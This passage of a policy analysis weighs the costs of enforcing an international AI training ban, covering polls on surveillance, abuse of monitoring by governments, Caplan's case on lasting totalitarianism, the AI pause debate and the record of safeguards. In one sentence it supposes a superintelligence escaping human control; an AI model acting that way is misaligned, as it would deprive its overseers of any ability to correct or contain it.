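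These cases don't show how often such expansion happens, because systems that keep to their original purpose seldom make the news. German law, for instance, kept the police from using the records of the country's motorway truck toll despite several proposals to allow it. But the cases do suggest favouring designs that are hard to repurpose. A program that inspects what each computer is running could be updated to search for pirated films or political writing, while a meter that can only count arithmetic operations would be of little use for either.

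### What the public might accept

Polls about surveillance against terrorism and crime give some idea of how people would react to monitoring for a training ban. In July 2013, a few weeks after Snowden's leak, a Pew poll cited by Marthews and Tucker found that 50 percent of Americans approved of the programs revealed by then and 44 percent disapproved. By January 2014, 53 percent disapproved.

Support for surveillance has also faded over longer periods. In a 2011 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 47 percent of Americans favored letting the government read foreigners' emails without a warrant to counter threats. Ten years later, about a quarter did. A monitoring system that began with public support after an AI disaster might not keep that support for thirty years without another disaster, and successful prevention would make the danger look less real.

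People are much less willing to be watched at home. In 2023 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked 2,000 Americans about government cameras in every household to reduce domestic violence and other crimes. Fourteen percent of all respondents and 29 percent of those under 30 were in favor. Support for device monitoring could be considerably higher, because a meter in a graphics card is far less intrusive than a camera and extinction is a greater danger than the crimes in the question.

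In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. That result shows support for the aim of a ban, but respondents who pictured inspectors at large companies might feel differently about monitoring software on their own computers.

### Weighing these costs against extinction

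Supporters of strict monitoring can reply that these harms are minor compared with human extinction. If hidden training by small groups carried a 1 percent chance of extinction over thirty years, and device monitoring halved that risk, monitoring would save 40 million lives in expectation, without counting future generations. Few people would reject it to avoid 100,000 unnecessary inspections and some self-censorship.

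The reply is strong if the numbers are roughly right, but it assumes that the monitoring works. Its net effect on the risk of extinction is:

reduction in risk = risk from hidden training × share of that risk removed − any new risk the monitoring creates

Monitoring may remove a much smaller share of the risk than the share of illegal runs that police stop, because a single completed run could be fatal. Estimates of its benefit should also exclude runs that chip registers, buybacks or informants would have stopped anyway. A skilled offender might remove the meter or use an old card that never had one, and the system would then mostly watch people who were obeying the law.

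Even with stakes this high, advocates of device monitoring need evidence that it would reduce the risk by clearly more than it might add. In the example above, removing a thousandth of the risk would save 80,000 lives in expectation. But that is a reduction of only one chance in 100,000, which a side effect of similar size could easily outweigh. For instance, chasing false alarms might draw inspectors away from large data centers, or resentment might turn a few skilled people against the ban. If so small a reduction were enough, it would also justify almost any other intrusion that might help slightly.

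Governments could gather some of that evidence before imposing monitoring on everyone. They could pay volunteers to have the meters installed, then have testers secretly carry out harmless training runs that break the rules. If the system caught all of 300 such runs, they could be about 95 percent confident that it would catch at least 99 percent of similar ones. Real offenders might hide better than the testers, so a good result would not prove that the system would catch them. But a system that missed many of the test runs would not be worth imposing, even to someone who thought extinction likely.

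## Whether the enforcement apparatus would enable authoritarian rule

A monitoring system that caught every illegal training run could still be dangerous in three ways. Officials could use it against critics and political opponents. It could make an authoritarian government hard to remove. And if one regime ran it across the whole world, that regime would have no foreign rival, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee.

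### Turning the apparatus on opponents

Elected governments have often used powers meant for catching spies and criminals against their opponents. In 1963 the FBI got permission to tap Martin Luther King Jr.'s telephones because of an adviser's alleged communist ties. It went on to record his private life, and in 1964 it mailed him an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. Between 2017 and 2022, Polish agencies used Pegasus, Israeli spyware that takes over a phone, against 578 people, according to the prosecutor general of the next government. One of them was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition party's election campaign in 2019.

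How much an AI ban would add to such powers depends on the level of monitoring.

| Level | What it would give a government that wanted to suppress opponents |
|---|---|
| Facility monitoring | Power to deny large-scale computing to a company or newspaper; very little information about individuals |
| Supplier monitoring | Lists of people who bought certain hardware or used a lot of electricity, which could serve as pretexts for searches |
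| Device monitoring | Knowledge of what people run on their own computers and, with remote licenses, power to switch the computers off |
| Population-wide monitoring | Knowledge of whom people meet, what they say and where they go |

Inspectors who count chips in a data center don't learn who attended a protest. The danger to political opponents is much greater if officials can see what individuals do on their own computers.

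A government that did not build the system could also abuse it. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept an unusually complete population register that included people's religion. The German occupiers used it to find Jews, and about three-quarters of Dutch Jews died, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians attribute only part of that difference to the register, and also cite other causes such as the way the Germans governed each country. The officials who designed the register had not planned for an occupation, and a monitoring system meant to last decades would probably outlast many governments.

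### The labor of watching people

Past surveillance states needed enormous staffs. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million people. That was one employee for every 180 inhabitants and one informer for every 87. At the same ratios, the United States would need about 1.9 million employees and 3.9 million informers.

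Much of this labor went into listening, reading and filing, which AI can now do cheaply. Suppose a person speaks 16,000 words a day and a small language model can read a million tokens (about 750,000 words) for ten cents. Reading everything one person says in a year would then cost 78 cents, and reading everything the whole East German population said would cost about $13 million. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost more. Analyzing images would also cost more. If a camera took one picture every ten seconds and each picture used 1,000 tokens, a year of analysis would cost about $315, more than twice the $140 a person that Bostrom imagined for his entire system. But a tenfold fall in the price of AI would cut this to about $32.

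James Ball, a journalist who reported on the Snowden documents for the *Guardian*, thinks a shortage of people to go through surveillance data has protected the public without their knowing it, and that AI removes this protection. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026), he recalls that the NSA collected far more data than it could analyze, and that London has cameras everywhere but hardly anyone watching the recordings. He imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI-controlled accounts that build up a posting history for months and then join the private chat groups where people organize protests, doing the work of the Stasi's informers. Ball argues that all the technology for this already exists.

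The draft agreement would let governments and companies keep running existing models, which are already good enough to read messages and recognize faces. A government could therefore use AI for surveillance with or without a moratorium on training. The moratorium would matter mainly if it gave the government new data to analyze, or a legal reason to collect data it could not collect before.

### Evidence from China and other autocracies

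The best quantitative evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared the timing of local unrest with local governments' purchases of facial recognition. The data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest in an area, officials there bought more facial recognition, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

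The second finding was harder to establish because officials buy cameras where they expect trouble. So Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not whether a city already owns the technology. In places that had bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that usually favors protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This is reasonable indirect evidence, though places that bought more cameras may also have hired more police or tightened control in other ways. The data on unrest came from news reports, so they would miss protests that censors kept out of the news.

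The study also found that government demand for surveillance helped its suppliers innovate. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes a cycle in which surveillance technology quells dissent while spending on it strengthens the country's AI industry. Enforcing a moratorium could create a similar industry, with a commercial interest in selling its monitoring tools for other purposes.

Fewer protests don't necessarily mean a longer-lasting regime. In a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright reported that 37 of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017. The survivors had used significantly more digital repression, such as online censorship and monitoring, than those that fell. That is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. Rich, well-organized dictatorships, for example, can afford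 better technology and might have survived without it.

Owning surveillance tools does not make a country authoritarian. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that at least 75 of 176 countries used AI for surveillance, including about half of the advanced democracies. These tools seem to strengthen governments that already repress people. There is much less evidence that they turn democracies into dictatorships, though cheap AI surveillance is too new for its long-term effects to show.

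### Whether surveillance makes tyranny last

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian government could rule indefinitely. He uses "totalitarian" to mean a government that tries to remake human behavior through terror and an all-embracing ideology, as under Stalin, Hitler and Mao. He distinguishes this from ordinary authoritarian rule, which has often lasted a long time without special technology.

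Caplan argues that the weak point of totalitarian governments was succession, not control of the public. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their subjects starved, and each ruled until he died. Hitler fell only because he lost a war. But later Soviet and Chinese leaders were unwilling to keep accepting the human and economic harm the old system caused. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave laborers, Deng Xiaoping moved China toward markets, and Gorbachev began reforms that he couldn't control.

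Caplan therefore thinks that better monitoring of the public would probably not make totalitarian rule last longer. It would make dissent easier to root out, but fear already kept the public quiet. In his view, the real threat to such a government is a secret skeptic rising through the ruling party. He worries more about technologies that could expose or prevent such skeptics, such as brain scans and genetic screening, and about drugs that would let a dictator live for centuries.

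The fall of East Germany fits this argument. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but on October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces let them pass. Moscow had stopped propping up its allies and local officials were unwilling to order a massacre, and more informers would not have changed either.

AI could weaken Caplan's reassurance because governments could use it to monitor their own officials. A program that read every message a party member had sent for twenty years might identify a reformer like Gorbachev before he was promoted. AI could also replace some of the officials and soldiers whose refusal to obey has ended past regimes. Neither use requires monitoring home computers for illegal training, but such monitoring would make it easier to watch officials because it would cover their private machines.

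Caplan admits that he has very few cases, since the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as little more than one case. North Korea also shows that a regime can solve the succession problem without advanced technology. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, and its government has lasted more than 75 years.

### A world with no outside

Caplan gives foreign countries much of the credit for ending totalitarian rule. Soviet and Chinese leaders could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, which undermined their faith in their own system. A regime can cut itself off, but then it learns nothing from other countries and gradually falls behind them. If one totalitarian government ruled the whole world, its leaders would see no better way of life to copy, and it could stagnate without a rival overtaking it.

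Caplan puts the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5 percent. His estimate is 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall and 25 percent if it falls to one. He presents these numbers as guesses meant to clarify debate. The overall estimate also depends on how likely the world is to unite under one government. If those two outcomes were the only possibilities, 5 percent would imply about a one-in-five chance of unification.

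Other writers add reasons to value having many countries. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving away. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Ilya Somin puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at far below 50 percent even under a world government, but thinks the harm would be great enough to make a much smaller risk worrying. James Hughes, who has favored world government since 1978, objects in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (Hughes, 2008) that people who fear government tend to forget that anarchy has risks too.

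Countries under an AI treaty would keep their own laws, armies and economies, and a dissident could still leave one for another, so the treaty would not be a world government. Nuclear inspections have covered most of the world for decades without merging any states. By Caplan's reasoning, a treaty that only inspected data centers should add little to the risk of permanent totalitarianism.

A treaty that required device monitoring everywhere would come closer to the totalitarian world government Caplan fears. Someone who fled a hostile government would find the same monitoring on every computer abroad, and if the treaty body shared its data, the new government might hold the same file on them. The countries enforcing the treaty would also have to coerce any country that refused. Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for creating a world government that later turned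 totalitarian. He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity would otherwise be doomed, so his advice depends on whether the fears are exaggerated.

Caplan also gives supporters of an AI ban a practical reason to worry about tyranny. Subordinates in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. A frightened bureaucracy might conceal a secret training project or a failed safety test from the leaders responsible for preventing a catastrophe.

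### The dispute over a long pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose applied this argument to AI in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She doubts the world could establish a global pause and thinks one would do more harm than good, because enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much. She also expects enforcement to get harder every year. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty.

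Belrose refers readers to Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett of MIRI) for the case about tyranny. Barnett argues that it would be difficult to get countries to cooperate. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens because any country that breaks ranks attracts money from the others, and a country that broke ranks on AI might gain far more. The cost of training would also keep falling. Even if an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, a halving of the price every two to three years would cancel the increase within about a decade. Stopping algorithmic progress would mean policing what researchers write. Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state.

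Defenders of a pause replied that people and governments would almost certainly abandon it before accepting such a state. That seems likely if a government announced the whole system at once. But a ban could tighten in small steps, as Sacramento's electricity cut-off did, and each step would look like a modest change to an existing law. The defenders also concede half of the objection, because a ban that governments abandon when it becomes too intrusive does not last for decades.

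A similar exchange in 2023 concerned data centers. One side protested that nobody was proposing a global surveillance state, since governments would monitor only large concentrations of special chips and could do so without exposing private data. Critics made three replies:

- Shavit's scheme for checking chips was a list of research problems, as his paper acknowledged, and not a finished system.
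- If developers learned to train models over ordinary internet connections, governments would extend the monitoring beyond data centers.
- A government might choose a more intrusive design even if a private one existed.

Later events have partly supported the second reply. Distributed training has improved, and the draft agreement already covers chips linked across separate sites. But it would restrict research rather than monitor home computers. So monitoring tends to expand as the technology changes, but it need not take the form the critics predicted.

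### Is unrestricted development worse?

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse a system that centralizes computing, monitors training and tracks researchers, but they argue that the alternative is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. Those people might gain enough economic and military power to rule permanently. A ban would prevent this and give societies time to build institutions that could govern a superintelligence.

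Enforcement requires inspecting data centers, but a chip register gives a would-be dictator very little power compared with an obedient superintelligence, which might give him almost total power. This comparison is persuasive, though three parts of the argument need qualifying.

The researchers' warning about dictatorship assumes that a superintelligence would obey its makers. A superintelligence that escaped human control would be a catastrophe, but it would not put its makers in power. The more pessimistic the researchers are about solving alignment, the less likely they should consider such a dictatorship. Their case for a ban then rests mostly on the risk of extinction. Weaker AI could still help someone seize power, but a ban would leave much of that AI in use.

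Power may also be harder to concentrate than they suggest. Caplan thought it highly implausible that the first country to make a technological breakthrough could keep its monopoly long enough to subjugate the rest. The short lag between closed models and freely available ones supports his view, at least for today's AI. But a lead of a few months might be enough if AI systems were improving themselves very quickly.

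The ban would also concentrate power. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly. When the ban ended, the governments that knew the most about the world's chips and researchers would be well placed to build superintelligence first.

A rough calculation shows how the comparison changes as monitoring spreads. Let A be the chance that unrestricted development leads to lasting authoritarian rule, M the chance that the monitoring apparatus does so, and F the chance that the ban fails and somebody builds superintelligence anyway. If these chances are small and independent, and a failed ban leaves the original danger unchanged:

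risk with a ban = M + F × A

The ban reduces the risk of authoritarian rule only if M, the risk added by its enforcement apparatus, is less than A × (1 − F), where A is the risk from AI without a ban and F is the chance that the ban fails. If A is 10 percent, M must be below 7 percent when the ban has a 30 percent chance of failing, and below 3 percent when it has a 70 percent chance of failing.

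Better algorithms would raise both F and M, by making violations harder to find and pushing governments toward device monitoring. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the formula can't show when enforcement would do more harm than good. It does show that even if inspecting data centers is better than unrestricted development, monitoring homes may not be. Scher and colleagues compare only their own plan, which excludes device monitoring, with unrestricted development. Advocates of going further would have to redo the comparison and include milder options, such as licensing AI companies or breaking up control of the most powerful systems.

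### Who would control the AI inspectors

If governments watched millions of devices, AI systems would have to do most of the monitoring. This could protect people in some ways. It would avoid the risk that human monitors gossip, take bribes or look up former girlfriends, and a court could test a program on thousands of invented cases before officials used it. Barnett and Scher suggest that operators could also erase the data the program had processed.

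Human inspectors provide a protection against abuse that AI inspectors might not, because a few of them may expose what they see, as Edward Snowden did. An AI inspector would probably leak only if its developers had designed it to, and a change in its instructions could redirect every copy overnight. In the Stasi, a new order had to pass through thousands of people, some of whom might have delayed it, ignored it or told someone in the West.

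Whoever wrote the inspector's instructions would therefore hold much of the power. A company that supplied the model might refuse some uses. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred the US Defense Department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans. But such a refusal has limited effect when a government can turn to another supplier or download an open-weight model.

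A moratorium could add to this power if it ever covered inference. Officials would then run their own models and also decide which models other people could run. Critics in the 2023 exchange feared this, since a government that could prohibit AI systems it disliked would control access to a resource that businesses, journalists and opposition parties increasingly need. A partial remedy would be to guarantee the public access to models as capable as the ones officials use for enforcement.

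### How well safeguards have held

Scher and colleagues name three safeguards against abuse: control by several countries, narrowly defined powers, and transparency. They don't describe in detail how these would work. Laws also often give emergency powers an expiry date. All four safeguards have a mixed record.

Sharing control of enforcement among several countries might not prevent its abuse. Interpol, which passes police alerts between nearly 200 countries, forbids political cases. China nevertheless used it for years to seek the arrest of Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany, until Interpol deleted the alert in 2018. A member can also use inspections for its own purposes. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US agents had used United Nations weapons inspections as cover for spying on Iraq. Under the AI agreement, the United States and China would each have a strong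 motive to expose the other's cheating but little reason to protect the other's citizens.

**Narrow powers.** Congress suspended the legal confidentiality of individual census answers in 1942, and the next year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for three purposes, and by 1950 officials were using them for 39. Nuclear inspections have a better record, partly because the measurements have few other uses. A government can't identify its critics from a list of fuel rods or a list of chips in a data center.

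An expiry date forces a vote on whether to keep a power, which helps when legislators are free to vote no and know what they are voting on. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler make laws without parliament, was due to lapse after four years, but a parliament he controlled renewed it twice. The USA PATRIOT Act set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent. The NSA used one of the remaining temporary provisions to collect telephone records in bulk. When that provision came up for renewal in 2015, after Snowden's leak had exposed the program, Congress ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the underlying power lapse.

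**Open audits.** The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's reports showed that independent auditors with access to classified information can discover that a program barely works. But in January 2025 President Trump removed three of the Board's members, which left too few to open new investigations. Auditors offer little protection against a government that can dismiss them. An AI treaty could have other countries appoint some of each country's auditors, but governments would then have to trust foreigners with their citizens' data.

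Britain is the clearest case of a country dismantling such a system. It abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952, after a judge criticized the police for demanding them from motorists. In 2006 it passed a law creating new cards and a national register. The parties that won power in 2010 had promised to scrap both, and early in 2011 officials destroyed the hard drives that held the register. The system was new and only about 15,000 people had cards, so little depended on it. A monitoring network that had protected the world from AI for twenty years would be much harder to give up, because its defenders could argue that the danger would return as soon as it closed.

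These safeguards worked best where voters could replace the government, courts could rule against it and newspapers could report what it had done. China lacks all three, and it would be one of the two countries in charge of the agreement. The treaty could limit what inspectors hand over to Beijing, but it could do little about monitoring equipment that the Chinese government operated inside China.
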